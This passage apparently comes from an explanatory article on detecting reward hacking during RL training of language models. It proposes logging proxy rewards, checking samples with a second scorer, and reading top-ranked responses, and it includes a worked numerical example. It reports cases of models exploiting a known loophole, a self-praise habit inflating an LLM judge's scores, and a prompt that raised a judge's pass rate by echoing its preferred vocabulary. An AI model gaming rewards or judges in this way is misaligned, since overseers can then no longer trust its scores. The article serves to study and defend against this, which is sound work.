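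The forecasts can help a developer choose a safer set-up. When the researchers used the simulator to select four orderings of the training problems, the onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings. But the method works only for an exploit that the developer already knows how to detect.

Deng and colleagues plan to release the dataset, which could also be used to test the gap between best and average reward, since it records each response's reward and whether the response exploited the loophole. The gap may be a poor warning signal here, because a successful exploit earned the same full reward as a correct solution.

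### A monitoring procedure

The evidence supports routinely logging the two proxy rewards, checking a sample of responses with another scorer, and reading some of them, but it doesn't justify stopping a run automatically because of the gap between the rewards.

At each checkpoint, the developer samples the same number of responses to the same held-out prompts at the same temperature, because changing any of these can itself change the gap between best-response reward and average candidate reward. The same version of the reward model should score all the responses.

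Every score is worth saving, not only the two averages. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that comparing average proxy and gold rewards misses disagreements among the highest rewards, which affect training more, so it compares whole distributions of rewards on 2,000 held-out prompts. With all the scores, a developer can also calculate the median or the best reward for a smaller candidate set, and count sets where every score is high separately from sets where every score is low.

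A second scorer then grades two responses to each prompt, the top-ranked one and one drawn at random from the whole set. The random responses' grades measure the policy's typical quality, while the top-ranked responses' grades measure the quality of what the proxy is encouraging. If the top-ranked responses are no longer better than the random ones, further training on the proxy may stop improving the policy or make it worse. In theory, this sign could appear before typical quality falls, but it would need the same tests as any other early-warning signal.

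Suppose a developer uses 200 prompts with eight responses each, and the second scorer gives grades from 0 to 10.

| Measure | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, top-ranked response | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Proxy reward, average of all eight | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Gap between best and average reward | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Second scorer, top-ranked response | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Second scorer, random response | 5.8 | 6.0 |

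Both proxy rewards have risen by 1.4, so the gap between them is unchanged and the proxy shows no sign of trouble. But the top-ranked response has lost 0.6 points on the second scorer. It was 0.6 points better than a random response at step 200 and is 0.2 points worse at step 400. The random response has still improved slightly, so the policy as a whole may not have deteriorated yet.

If the difference between the two grades has a standard deviation of 2.0 across prompts, its average over 200 prompts has a standard error of 0.14. The lead of 0.6 at step 200 is more than four times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The deficit of 0.2 at step 400 is only 1.4 times the standard error, so the developer can conclude that the top-ranked responses have lost most or all of their advantage, but not that they are now worse than random ones. Using 800 prompts would halve the standard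 error.

Wahi describes a real case with the same pattern, though it involved changing a prompt rather than the model's weights. The new prompt raised the pass rate on a judge's check of the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

The next step is to read top-ranked responses from both checkpoints side by side. A phrase, format or claim that is common at step 400 but rare at step 200 could be an exploit, and the developer can check whether it raises the proxy reward without improving the answer. If the responses look fine, the second scorer may be wrong.

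New prompts are still needed with a second scorer because, as Wahi points out, it may be grading the same kinds of prompts as the first. A developer who repeatedly uses one set of prompts to decide when to stop may also end up choosing a checkpoint that happens to suit those prompts, so it is best to keep another test set untouched until the end.

The second scorer may share the first one's errors. One of the models that Wang and colleagues trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7% on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3% for a model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favoured some of the habits that training had rewarded. Adding more language model judges may not help if they all favour those habits, so for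 at least some prompts the second score should come from people or from a program that checks the answer.
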